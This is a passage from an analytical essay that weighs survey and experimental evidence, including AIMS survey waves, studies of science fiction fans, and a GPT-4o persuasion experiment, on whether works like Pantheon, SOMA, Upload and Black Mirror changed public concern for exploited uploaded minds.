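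*Pantheon* has reached at least one very influential viewer in AI. ChinaTalk introduces Ken Liu as the author behind "Sam Altman's favorite show", and Altman heads OpenAI. The description doesn't show whether Altman sees the series as a warning about the treatment of digital minds. He could equally enjoy it for other reasons, such as the family drama or the Dyson sphere.

In *AMC's animated series "Pantheon" is relevant to our interests*, ben.smith (2022) recommended the series to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He recommended it as a picture of fast take-off, a scenario in which machine intelligence becomes overwhelmingly powerful in a short time. He thought the series showed the dangers of uploaded intelligence much as people in his community imagined the dangers of AI. He was using it to illustrate the threat from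 digital minds rather than threats to them.

Marinotti and Lubin's legal article on *Upload* is a better example of fiction helping an argument about exploitation, although they already knew the law and used the series only as a case to apply it to.

*Science Fiction as a Guide for AI, Personhood, and Moral Consideration* (Backman-Daniels, November 2025) makes the strongest recent argument for taking science fiction seriously in this area, but it uses a robot story by Isaac Asimov and two episodes of *Black Mirror* rather than any of the three works. One of the episodes, "White Christmas", came out in 2014, the year before *SOMA*. In it, a company copies a customer's mind into an egg-shaped device called a cookie. The copy has to run the customer's house, opening the blinds and making coffee exactly as she likes it, but the copy thinks she is the customer and refuses. A company representative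 then speeds up the copy's experience of time, so that she spends what feels like months or years alone while seconds pass outside, until she gives in.

The treatment of the copy in *Black Mirror*'s "White Christmas" fits the international definition of forced labor better than anything in *SOMA*, *Pantheon* or *Upload*. The copy refuses to do a job, and somebody punishes her until she does it. *Black Mirror* is also far more famous than *Pantheon*. If fiction taught the public that an owner might enslave a copied mind, "White Christmas" has at least as good a claim to have done so, and it came out earlier.

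Backman-Daniels uses the episode both to illustrate her argument and to support it. She argues that if a copy shows the same signs of suffering as a human being, we should in practice give its suffering the same weight, even though we can't be certain it is conscious. She adds that people who get used to mistreating copies might end up treating humans the same way. A story can support this kind of argument as a thought experiment does, by making us notice what we would think if the case were real, but it can't show that any actual machine is conscious, because the writer decides that the cookie can suffer.

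She also argues that science fiction brings moral questions to people who would never read academic philosophy. That is plausible as a claim about what fiction can do, but it doesn't measure what these episodes did. She suggests that philosophers may avoid discussing science fiction because they fear their colleagues will stop taking them seriously. If she is right, some of them could have got an idea from *Pantheon* without crediting it.

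This is one reason not to read too much into the fact that the newsletters don't mention these works. Another is that they are two issues of one publication, and a legislator could have quoted *Upload* in a committee hearing without its editors hearing about it. The newsletters are better evidence against the narrower idea that campaigners took up these works and spread their message, because *Pantheon* would be an especially useful example for a writer explaining brain emulation to newcomers.

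Citations would be weak evidence of influence in any case. People often form an opinion first and then look for an example, and a popular series makes a good one whether or not it changed anyone's mind. Most viewers whose minds it did change have no reason to cite it.

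## Surveys of concern for uploaded minds and of science fiction audiences

Most people who watch a series or finish a game never write about it, so the best way to find out what they think is to ask a large sample of them. The most useful survey for this is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults, and many of its questions are about whether people could wrong an AI. The Sentience Institute, a research organization in New York, started it in late 2021, six years after *SOMA* came out and a year and a half after *Upload* did, so it has no measurements from before either one.

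### How the AIMS survey works

For the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), the polling company Ipsos recruited people to match the adult population in age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct any remaining mismatch. They ran further waves in 2023 and 2024, and a one-off supplement about AI safety in mid-2023 that included a few questions on uploading and science fiction.

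| Survey | Dates | Adults | New since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | |
| Second wave | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | *Upload* season 2, LaMDA affair, *Pantheon* season 1, ChatGPT |
| Supplement | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | Nothing from the three works |
| Third wave | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | *Pantheon* season 2, *Upload* season 3 |

The researchers told respondents that "robots/AIs" are intelligent entities built by humans, and gave robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving programs as examples. They defined sentient robots/AIs as those that can have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. By this definition, David Kim in *Pantheon* is a sentient AI. But someone answering a question about robots/AIs in general was probably thinking of a household robot or a chatbot, so most AIMS results are weak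 evidence of how people view uploads in particular.

### Concern for copies of human brains

One set of questions asked about uploads separately, having respondents rate how much moral concern they thought they should show for each of 11 types of AI on a five-point scale. Pauketat and colleagues found that in 2021 "exact digital copies of human brains" had the highest average score, 3.33, and AI video game characters had the lowest, 2.46. Brandon Wan could fit both categories, since he is a copied mind in *SOMA*'s story and a video game character to the player.

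Brain copies again had the highest score in 2023, at 3.43. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that this score differed significantly from that of every other type on the list.

Americans therefore seem willing to see an upload as a possible victim. *Pantheon* can't explain the 2021 score, because the series didn't start until the following September. *SOMA* and *Upload* could have contributed, but the survey's wording is a simpler explanation. The phrase "exact digital copy of a human brain" strongly suggests a human mind, so even someone who had never seen a story about uploading could infer that the copy might be harmed.

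The 2021 results give this explanation some support, because respondents tended to show more concern for types of AI that they saw as more connected to humans. The connectedness question may partly have measured how much people use something, since respondents that year rated AI personal assistants as more connected to humans than exact digital copies of animals. But connectedness can't be the whole reason, because in 2023 people rated brain copies about as connected to humans as "complex language algorithms", the category that includes chatbots, and still gave the brain copies more moral concern.

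The score also doesn't show what people thought might happen to a brain copy. A respondent who gave the copy five out of five could have been imagining torture, deletion or loneliness, and might never have imagined it having a job.

### Questions about AI labor

The AIMS question closest to forced labor is whether respondents support a global ban on using sentient robots/AIs "for labor without their consent". In 2021 this ban had less support than a ban on developing sentient AI at all, which 57.7% of people with an opinion favored. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may not have thought of consent as something that applies to AIs. If so, many Americans had not yet absorbed the labor claim's basic idea, that a digital mind could be made to work against its will.

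Cruelty drew much stronger objections. In the same survey, 81.6% agreed that sentient AIs deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them, and 75.8% agreed that it is right to protect them from vindictive or retaliatory punishment. Comparing these results with the labor question is a little unfair, because it is easier to agree that somebody deserves protection than to support a worldwide ban. Still, the large gap of more than 20 points suggests that the public would object more readily to Carl Semken's pain in *SOMA* than to Vinod Chanda's contented office work in *Pantheon*.

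Another question was about supporting "campaigns against the exploitation" of AIs. When it specified sentient AIs, 55.8% agreed, compared with 53.0% in the supplement, which left out the word "sentient". Both figures exclude people with no opinion, who made up about 18% of respondents on average for this group of questions in 2021. If about as many had no opinion on this one, fewer than half of all respondents supported such campaigns.

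Sentience made surprisingly little difference. An AI that feels nothing can't suffer from overwork, so people worried about exploited AIs ought to care a great deal whether the AIs are sentient. Some respondents may have assumed that all the AIs had feelings, particularly as the definition they had read mentioned copies of human brains. Others may simply have disliked the word "exploitation", or have thought the question was about companies misusing technology. The main survey also concentrated on morality and the supplement on safety, so the missing word isn't the only possible reason for the difference of nearly three points, or for its small size.

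The largest majority in this area took the other side, with 80.1% agreeing in 2021 that robots/AIs should be subservient to humans. The researchers based this question on a 2010 essay by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argued that robots should be slaves. Bryson meant that people shouldn't build machines that could be wronged, but the survey question didn't include this point. Some respondents must both want AIs to serve humans and support campaigns against exploiting them, since the two groups add up to far more than 100%. These views are compatible if "subservient" means something like obeying reasonable instructions, as most employees do, but harder to reconcile if it means having no right to refuse.

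Pauketat and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine a future in which sentient AIs are widespread, and to estimate how much people would exploit them for their labor. The average answer was 3.26, slightly below the 3.40 for their use in scientific and medical research. This is probably the best survey evidence that the public associated digital minds with labor abuse, and it dates from before *Pantheon* and ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that such forecasts may come from science fiction or the news. Respondents could also have been reasoning from history, since people have often exploited workers who couldn't refuse. Those who expected exploitation didn't necessarily object to it, since a respondent who thinks machines exist to be used could also give a high estimate.

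None of the AIMS questions is about an AI's pay, working hours or freedom to quit. The closest one to control of an upload's memory is the statement that reprogramming sentient AIs without their consent is wrong. Pauketat and colleagues give it as an example of a context where people were less supportive of AIs. On pay, *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* (Pauketat and Anthis, 2022) mentions a 2020 study by Lima and colleagues that included an AI's right to hold assets. An upload would need that right to keep any wages, though it wouldn't oblige an employer to pay them. Support for the right increased when the researchers described the AIs as fully autonomous.

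### Why the trends can't isolate the shows

Average concern for brain copies rose by 0.10 between 2021 and 2023. Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 measures across the two waves. About five would probably look significant by chance alone, so the researchers applied a statistical correction, after which nine changes remained significant. They report that concern rose significantly for animal-like companion robots, but treat the increases for other specific types of AI as changes in raw scores that may not mean anything.

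When researchers later analyzed all 3,500 respondents from 2021 and 2023 together, including those in the supplement, they did find a significant rise in moral concern for AI well-being. But the proportion who thought sentient AIs deserve respect fell from about 75% in 2021 to 71% in 2023, and support for giving them legal rights hardly changed, at 37% and then 38%.

Even a clear increase would be hard to credit to *Upload* or to *Pantheon*, a cartoon on a small streaming service, because the LaMDA affair and the release of ChatGPT also came in the 17 months between the first two waves. Respondents in 2023 reported significantly more exposure to stories and information about AI, which Pauketat and colleagues connect with the media attention that followed ChatGPT.

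The size of the audiences is another problem. If seeing one of the works raised a person's concern for brain copies by half a point, a large effect, a fifth of all American adults would have to see it to raise the national average by 0.10. There is no evidence that *Upload* reached that many, and *Pantheon* certainly didn't in its first season. The first million PC buyers of *SOMA* would account for at most about five people in a survey of 1,232. Even if all five became passionate defenders of uploads, the national average might not measurably change.

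The third wave extends the series to late 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports an unweighted average concern of 2.94 across all types of AI. The 2021 average must have been between the 2.46 for game characters and the 3.33 for brain copies, so there is no sign of a very large change. An average across all types also can't show whether concern about uploads in particular had risen. The researchers advise caution about the trends.

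Support for a ban on developing sentient AI changed more, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Fear of AI is a likelier explanation for most of the increase than concern that a sentient AI could suffer, though that concern may motivate some supporters and would fit the labor claim. The sense that AI is a threat rose significantly between the first two waves, and in the 2023 supplement people who were more cautious about AI tended to show less concern for how others treat it. *Pantheon* could have moved its viewers in either direction, since its kidnapped engineer is a sympathetic victim who later steals nuclear codes.

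### Science fiction fans

Comparing people within one survey avoids some of these problems, because they all answer at about the same time and have lived through the same news. If fiction makes people care about digital minds, people who consume more of it should care more.

In the 2023 supplement survey, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked people how strongly they agreed with the statement "I am a sci-fi fan". Stronger fans were more concerned about the treatment of AIs and more supportive of a bill of rights to protect sentient ones. They also trusted AIs more and felt more positive emotions towards them, which is a little surprising if fans get their opinions from stories about computers that kill people.

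Pauketat and Anthis had already found a similar link in 2021. They paid 300 Americans to complete an online questionnaire and analyzed the 283 who passed an attention check. Four questions measured how much people identified as science fiction fans, for example whether they were glad to be one. The researchers compared this with more than a dozen other possible predictors of concern for AIs, including personality traits, views about social hierarchy and affinity for technology. Identifying as a fan was among the strongest predictors, along with positive emotions towards AIs, a belief that machines can have spirits, and a lack of prejudice against beings not made of living tissue.

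To measure concern, respondents were asked to rate the minds of AIs, the value of their feelings and the case for giving them various rights. Respondents could also donate part of a $2 bonus to an organization working to reduce the suffering of nonhumans. Even the donation was only a rough measure of concern for AIs, because the choices included two animal charities.

These results show that science fiction fans care more about AIs than other people do. But the fandom score doesn't measure whether someone has seen a particular kind of story, so a person who loves *Star Wars* and has never heard of uploading could get the top score. The link may also exist because people who already wonder what robots feel are drawn to science fiction.

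The questions about exposure to AI are even vaguer. In 2021, people with more exposure to "AI narratives" scored higher on five of six measures of moral consideration, while owning a robot or an AI device made no significant difference. Pauketat and colleagues concluded that stories and information might shape opinion more than owning the technology does. But their exposure score came from two questions. One asked how often people read or watched material about robots and AI, and it grouped films, comics, news, product descriptions and academic papers together. The other asked how often people interacted with AI devices. Someone who talked to a smart speaker every day but never watched science fiction could have scored fairly high.

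In the 2024 wave, the researchers also put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where academics recruit paid volunteers. These volunteers reported more exposure to AI than the national sample, and 64% of them had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% nationally. Yet they showed less moral concern, averaging 2.51 compared with 2.94 nationally. Within the samples, people with more exposure still tended to show more concern, so something else about the Prolific volunteers must have outweighed it. The researchers couldn't identify what it was, since differences such as age, income and politics explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern.

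This matters for the study of 283 people because its respondents also came from Prolific. Fans in the wider population may well be unusually concerned about AIs too, as the nationally representative supplement suggests. But the finding that fandom is one of the strongest predictors could partly reflect who volunteered.

### Who supports uploading

Surveys about uploading usually ask whether people approve of the technology. The 2023 supplement had two such questions. One asked respondents to place themselves between two positions. The favorable position was that uploaded people could use fewer resources, live free from disease and be more intelligent. The other was that they would no longer be truly human and would neglect the real world. Neither position mentioned who would own the computers or what the uploads might have to do in return for running time.

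Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 and found slight opposition to uploading. Support for "developing technology for uploading human minds to a computer system" averaged 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive. After allowing for age, income, politics, religion and other differences, each step up a four-level scale of viewing frequency went with an increase of about 0.31 in support. Someone who watched science fiction nearly every day would therefore be almost a point more supportive than a similar person who hardly ever watched it.

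Support for uploading was also higher among people who followed science news more, by 0.42 per step. This link is about as strong as the one with science fiction when each figure is multiplied by the typical spread of answers, which gives about 0.35 for news and 0.32 for science fiction. The adjustment matters because answers about news varied less, so one step was a bigger difference between people. Followers of science news, as well as the audience for upload stories, are therefore warmer towards the technology. Journalists had covered it too, for example when CNBC reported in April 2022 that Elon Musk thought people could one day download what makes them unique.

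The paper on the 2024 survey explains the science fiction result partly through cultivation, the theory that long exposure to a medium or genre gradually shifts beliefs toward what it usually depicts. The theory was first applied to television as a whole, and later researchers extended it to particular genres. The genre version fits these results better because total television and film viewing did not correlate significantly with views on uploading.

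It is less clear what view of uploading the genre is supposed to encourage. *SOMA*, *Pantheon* and the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas" portray it grimly. "San Junipero", another *Black Mirror* episode, is much kinder and reunites two lovers in a simulated town after death. If viewers simply absorbed the attitude of the average story, we would expect them to have mixed feelings about uploading rather than unusually positive ones.

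David Kirby, who studies science in films, argued in 2009 that a fictional technology can act as a prototype, because a story shows a large audience the technology working and gives them a reason to want it. Even a frightening story can have this effect. The 1992 horror film *The Lawnmower Man* helped create enthusiasm for virtual reality. A *Pantheon* viewer could similarly be horrified by Chanda's surgery and still envy his ability to do 12 days' work in 12 seconds.

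The same survey asked about terraforming, which means altering another planet so that people can live there. Following science news was linked about as strongly to support for terraforming as to support for uploading, as one would expect if people who follow science simply like ambitious technology. Science fiction viewing was linked about twice as strongly to support for uploading as to support for terraforming. General enthusiasm for technology therefore probably doesn't fully explain the viewers' attitudes, though the survey can't show whether upload stories account for the difference.

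*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) linked science fiction to approval of uploading before either television series aired. It reported four studies with 952 participants in all. In the pilot, 268 Americans read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's functions to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. The participants then said how strongly they approved of or condemned this.

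People who knew a lot about science fiction, or were keen on it, approved of the upload much more. Those who placed a high value on purity, or were easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned it more. These results held whether the scientist's mind went into an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. The paper came out two years before *Upload* began, so neither television series can have created the link between science fiction and approval.

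Older people were also more likely to condemn uploading. In a passage of the paper quoted in the LessWrong post *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, the researchers suggested that early exposure to the idea through books, films and pop culture could partly explain this. But older people may be warier of the technology for reasons unrelated to films. In the 2024 survey, they were also less supportive of terraforming.

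### Approval of uploading and concern for uploads

Someone can want mind uploading to exist without caring about the people who are uploaded. In Laakasuo and colleagues' story, a scientist uploads himself, and the story ends when he wakes up. A participant could approve because the scientist seemed to know what he was doing, without having any opinion about what an employer might later do to him.

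Some supporters of uploading might even like the prospect of cheap labor. Later research by Laakasuo, described in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, found that manipulative people, who tend to think the end justifies the means, were more likely to approve of the technology. They may just want to live forever, so this doesn't show that they want to exploit uploads. But the trait is unlikely to go with unusual compassion for copied workers, so approval of uploading is a poor measure of concern for them.

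Opposition is just as ambiguous. A respondent who concluded from *Pantheon* that companies would enslave uploads may well oppose developing uploading for that reason. This viewer fits the labor claim perfectly, but the 2024 survey would count them alongside someone who finds the whole idea disgusting and thinks an upload is only a fake person.

Approval and concern could rise together if a story convinces viewers that an upload is still the person who was scanned. Uploading would then look like survival, and mistreating the upload would look like mistreating a person. Laakasuo and colleagues found a hint of this belief. People who condemned suicide were more accepting of the scientist's choice, even though his body ends up on the floor. They would presumably have been less accepting if they thought he had killed himself, so many of them probably believed he was alive in the computer. Maddie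 Kim's hopes for her father depend on the same belief.

Another hint comes from the supplement, where science fiction fans were more concerned than other people about the treatment of AIs. If the fans who support uploading are also the ones who worry about AIs, seeing uploads as persons could explain both attitudes. But people can worry about AIs without approving of uploading. Respondents generally opposed uploading, yet most agreed that torturing AIs is wrong and that AIs deserve respect.

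The approval results are therefore compatible with the labor claim but barely support it. They fit the rival possibility that upload stories make the technology attractive at least as well.

### Which came first

All these comparisons of viewers and non-viewers come from cross-sectional surveys, which question each person only once and so can show that two things go together but not which caused the other. According to the paper on the 2024 survey, it might seem implausible that many people have strong enough opinions about uploading to affect what they watch. This is a fair point, but a more general trait, such as curiosity about strange ideas, could lead someone both to watch science fiction and to support uploading. The survey controlled for age, education and religion, but not for curiosity.

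Interviewing the same people twice is a better test than surveying them once. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) questioned a national sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and interviewed 1,205 of them again that September and October. By taking each person's first answers into account, they could see whether people who watched a lot of science fiction in March had become more or less favorable to AI by the autumn.

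On average, watching science fiction made no significant difference to how people's attitudes toward AI changed, but following technology news did. People who followed the news nearly every day had moved about 0.3 points further in favor of AI, on a five-point scale, than people who rarely followed it. Science fiction seemed to matter only in combination with other habits. Watching it went with a more favorable change among people who also followed technology news, and a less favorable one among people who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues.

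The first season of *Upload* happened to come out in May 2020, between the two interviews. If the series had changed many viewers' attitudes to AI, the change would most likely have appeared among regular science fiction viewers. But *Upload* is a comedy that may not have particularly attracted them, and the study measured support for AI, support for research funding and opposition to a ban. A viewer who had started to worry about Nathan being deleted could have given the same answers as before. The study is therefore good evidence against a simple cultivation effect on support for AI, but very weak evidence about sympathy for uploads.

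In the first interview, Brewer and colleagues also asked people what came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. About one in ten mentioned science fiction. *Terminator* had the most mentions (35), followed by *I, Robot* (15), the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (12), *2001: A Space Odyssey* (10) and *Star Trek* (5). Most of these stories are best known for machines that threaten people. *A.I.* is the exception most relevant to the treatment of machines, because it shows crowds watching the destruction of unwanted robots as entertainment. *SOMA* was the only one of the three works that respondents could have mentioned in March 2020, and it wasn't among the five most common answers. Some respondents may still have remembered it, since a question about artificial intelligence isn't an obvious cue for a game about a man whose brain was scanned.

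None of the surveys recorded whether people had played *SOMA* or watched *Upload* or *Pantheon*. Researchers could easily add a question about this, though for *SOMA* and *Pantheon* they would need a very large sample or one recruited from fans. To test the labor claim, they would also need to ask whether a company may own a copied employee, make him work without telling him he has died, or delete him if he refuses. They would still have to question people both before and after watching.

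## Experiments on stories, persuasion and concern for digital minds

Surveys can't show whether science fiction made its fans care about AIs or whether people who care about AIs like science fiction, so researchers need experiments in which they decide who watches what. Nobody seems to have run one with *SOMA*, *Pantheon* or *Upload* that measured concern for uploads. The closest is a small experiment with "White Christmas", the *Black Mirror* episode in which a company breaks the will of a copied mind. Students who saw more of the copy's ordeal felt sorrier for her, but their views about such minds in general didn't change.

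### Random assignment and absorption in a story

In a randomized experiment, chance decides whether each person sees the story. If enough people take part, those who see it and those who don't will be about equally curious, religious and fond of robots beforehand, and about equal in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the two groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the story caused the difference.

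Random assignment supports causal claims only about what was randomly assigned. Researchers who compare viewers who loved the film with viewers who were bored face the same problem as they would with a survey, because nobody was assigned to love it.

The best-known psychological theory of how fiction persuades is narrative transportation, which means absorption in a story. According to the theory, absorbed people argue less with what the story implies. A *Pantheon* viewer who is anxious for Vinod Chanda to escape his looped workday is unlikely to stop and ask whether software can be kidnapped, though the same viewer might ask this immediately when reading a newspaper column about the rights of uploads.

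In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues measured transportation, or absorption in a story, by having people rate six statements from 1 to 7, such as that they could picture themselves in the scene. The researchers distinguish transportation from identification with a character. A viewer can be absorbed in Chanda's plot without adopting his point of view, especially once he starts killing people.

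Even people absorbed in a story may not apply its ideas to the real world. Appel and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Rapp and others, in which people answering questions about the real world relied less on information from a fantastic story than on information from an ordinary one. A viewer could fully accept that uploads are people while watching *Pantheon* and no longer believe it when the episode ends.

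### Students watch "White Christmas"

In the *Black Mirror* experiment in *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Brandt randomly divided 102 American college students into three groups. All three watched four and a half minutes in which the copy learns what she is. The second and third groups also saw her punished with weeks of sensory deprivation until she obeys. Only the third group saw the last two minutes, in which she manages her owner's household.

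The third group felt significantly more concern for the copy than the first. This is experimental evidence that watching people mistreat an upload makes viewers sympathize with it. It doesn't show that her work contributed, because everyone who saw her working had also seen the punishment. They had also spent nearly three times as long with her as the first group had. A group that saw her work but not her punishment would have helped to separate the two effects.

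The students also answered general questions about "True AI", Brandt's term for sentient AI. On a six-point scale, they averaged 4.50 for agreement that it doesn't deserve cruelty and 3.10 for agreement that humans should be able to own it. Brandt calls the second figure moderate disagreement, although it is only 0.4 below the midpoint of 3.5. The groups didn't differ significantly in these views.

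One reason may be that every group had an upload story. If the opening scene alone turned students against owning copied minds, it would have done so in all three groups, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect. The groups were also small, with about 34 students in each, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers vary). Most films probably have a smaller effect than that on people's opinions.

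Another 67 people started the survey but didn't finish it. If the longer video led the students it upset most to quit, the remaining groups were no longer comparable.

Still, it is quite plausible that pity for one copy doesn't spread to copies in general. Viewers of *Upload* may want Nathan to be happy without forming an opinion on whether Horizen should have to pay him.

### Clips from *Upload* and *SOMA*

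Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) used two of the three works in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*. Their website told the stories of Nathan and Simon Jarrett through edited clips, with questions along the way, and 128 people spent an average of 71 minutes on it. Thirteen of them (10%) had definitely watched *Upload* before, and five (4%) had definitely played *SOMA*. All were paid volunteers, so these percentages aren't estimates for the general public, but they suggest that most participants didn't already know the stories.

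Participants picked from a list the three things that worried them most about uploading, and the researchers gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points, followed by life losing its meaning with 71. "Ownership of my mind" got 64, the same as religious objections and slightly fewer than hacking or being just a copy.

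After watching an hour of upload stories, participants worried about abuse and ownership, but their list of concerns didn't include being made to work. They were thinking about their own afterlives rather than what they might owe somebody else's copy. The researchers chose clips about themes such as copying, immortality and having a body, rather than labor.

After the clips, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter of the 82 people in an earlier online survey. Thornton and colleagues see this as a sign that people are becoming more open to uploading. The clips could also have made it more attractive, or the two groups could have differed. A control group would have helped separate these explanations, but the researchers couldn't afford one.

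### Robots with a past

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) measured people's actions as well as their words. They gave each of 101 people a mallet and asked them to hit a Hexbug Nano, a toy robot that looks like an insect. Some had first read a paragraph about "Frank", a friendly, easily distracted robot who likes the color red. Others had read about where the "object" had been and how oddly it had behaved since getting out of the building.

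People who had read about Frank hesitated for 5.4 seconds on average, and those who had read about the object's travels for 6.1 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for people who had read nothing. These differences only just reached significance in the tests Darling and colleagues used, which can detect an effect in only one direction. They would not have been significant at the 5% level in the usual two-sided tests. The evidence is stronger for robots that stayed still, where reading a story raised the average hesitation from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds.

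People who generally feel more concern for others hesitated longer, and for the motionless robots this link was stronger after a story. This suggests that sympathy was part of the reason for the hesitation. A few sentences can apparently make people slightly reluctant to hit a toy robot, but that is very different from thinking the robot should have days off.

Appel and colleagues tested the effect of a whole film on 56 students. About half watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an aging jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with his service robot. The others watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film about the inventor of a time machine. The two groups were equally absorbed. The robot film gave students a clearer idea of what service robots could do. The difference was a full point on a five-point scale, and it was almost as large two weeks later. But the film didn't make students significantly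 more willing to use such a robot.

The researchers emphasize an indirect effect, in which a clearer idea of the robots made students feel more connected to them, and this made them more willing to use one. Random assignment supports only the first step, and the evidence for the others is correlational.

The question about using a robot could also mislead anyone interested in robots as workers. A student who left *Robot and Frank* convinced that nobody should make a robot serve them would have counted as less accepting of robots. An earlier experiment by Mara and Appel could mislead in a similar way. A short story about a robot made the robot seem less eerie than a factual leaflet did, apparently because it came across as more human, but people may employ a robot they find less eerie without treating it any better.

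A video game is closer to *SOMA*, because the player has to act. *From Pixels to Principles* (Boch, 2025) reports two experiments with *Detroit: Become Human*, in which the player controls Kara, an android housekeeper who can defy her programming to protect a child from a violent father. In the first, 35 students played as Kara, and about half of them played a chapter in which she wonders about her own consciousness. Afterwards, students in both groups were more willing to let an android look after their children. Their views on relationships with androids, surgery by machines and the threat from technology didn't change significantly.

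Boch and her co-authors' averages imply that students' belief that machines could become conscious rose by about the same amount in both groups, by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 2 among those who played the extra chapter and 0.24 among those who didn't. They credit the chapter with strengthening this belief because the increase was significant only in the group that played it. In the second experiment, which had 50 participants and included a virtual-reality meeting with an android, players identified more with the android character but didn't consistently trust androids more or judge them differently.

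Kara is an unpaid domestic worker, so the game would be good for testing whether stories make people object to forced labor by machines. But the childcare question is about whether people would give an android a job, and someone could answer "yes" without believing that an android like Kara has the right to refuse it.

Many other experiments change the robot rather than the story. PsyPost's *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots* describes one in which 389 people read an invented news article about a robot that its owner had abused. They were more concerned when the article described the robot as having humanlike feelings or the ability to make its own decisions. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people watched someone mistreat a spider-like robot, a simple two-legged one or a humanoid. In another experiment, 1,163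 people judged AIs that differed in 11 features. A humanlike body was among the features that most increased how wrong it seemed to harm an AI.

Fictional uploads usually have faces and feelings and are polite, so audiences may sympathize with them for reasons that wouldn't apply to a faceless copy processing invoices. The abuse they suffer may also increase that sympathy. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2025), in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, mention two studies in which people saw more of a mind in an AI system when someone harmed it.

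### Does the genre matter?

*Does Being Exposed to Science Fiction Affect Your Moral Imagination and Creativity?* (Bisk, 2025) summarizes a preregistered experiment, published by Black and Barnes in 2021, on whether science fiction in general changes how people think. Some of the 221 participants watched science fiction television, and others watched realistic television. The researchers then measured creativity and moral imagination, the ability to think beyond one's current moral boundaries. The type of program made no significant difference.

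People who were more engaged showed more moral imagination in the science fiction group, but not in the realistic group. This fits the theory of transportation, but imaginative people may also find science fiction more engaging. Moral imagination is also a general ability, so someone could use it to think about uploads and still conclude that they have no rights.

*Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* (Dolan, 2025) describes a set of studies in China by Wu and Zhang that had more positive results. When 1,060 adults each recalled films from one of 12 genres, science fiction was the most strongly associated with awe. In two further experiments, nearly 1,000 people in total read a science fiction story, a realistic story on the same theme, or nothing. In one experiment, the characters fled an asteroid in the science fiction story and a wildfire in the realistic one.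 Those who read the science fiction story felt more awe and identified more with all humanity.

Whether this would help an upload may depend on whether the reader considers uploads human. Readers who agree with Laurie Lowell in *Pantheon* that they still are would include them in "all humanity". Those who agree with Chanda that uploads are something else might respond to the same solidarity by defending living workers against cheap digital competition.

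Wu and Zhang also followed 543 students for two months. Science fiction predicted later increases in awe, which predicted increases in identification with humanity. But students who already identified strongly with humanity also later sought out more science fiction, so the influence seems to run both ways.

Young and Carpenter studied a real political question, whether to ban weapons that choose their own targets. In an article on Good Authority, they report that calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They also asked respondents which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered this before the questions about weapons, and the other half afterwards. Being reminded of the films first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole.

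The exception was people who had seen a great deal of science fiction. They opposed the weapons more, and more strongly still if the film questions came first. The order of the questions was randomized, but how much science fiction people had already seen was not, so the result doesn't show that the films created their opposition.

These robots are also villains rather than victims, and a ban on weapons is quite different from a minimum wage for uploads. But the study is unusual because it tested fiction that people had already chosen to watch. If fiction affects opinions about uploads in the same way, *Pantheon* might influence hardly anyone besides its most devoted fans.

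### GPT-4o argues for digital humans

An experiment with a chatbot gives the best idea of how easily views about digital people can change. Researchers recruited 400 Americans, matched to the population in age, gender and politics, and analyzed the answers of 397. Participants read about future "digital humans", complete computer simulations of human bodies and brains that would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans.

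They then rated how bad it would be to harm a digital human, on a scale where 100 meant as bad as harming an ordinary person. They did the same for chimpanzees. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to discuss one of the two with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model instructed to argue that harming that being was as bad as harming a human. The conversation lasted four rounds, and participants were free to object. Finally, they saw their original ratings and could change them.

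| Average rating out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How bad it is to harm a digital human | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| How capable a digital human is of suffering | 53.7 | 63.7 |
| How bad it is to harm a chimpanzee | 83.9 | 87.6 |
| How capable a chimpanzee is of suffering | 87.3 | 90.0 |

*Each row is for people who discussed that being with GPT-4o.*

The rating for harming digital humans rose by 12.5 points, which the researchers calculated as about 0.6 standard deviations. The rating for harming chimpanzees had less room to rise.

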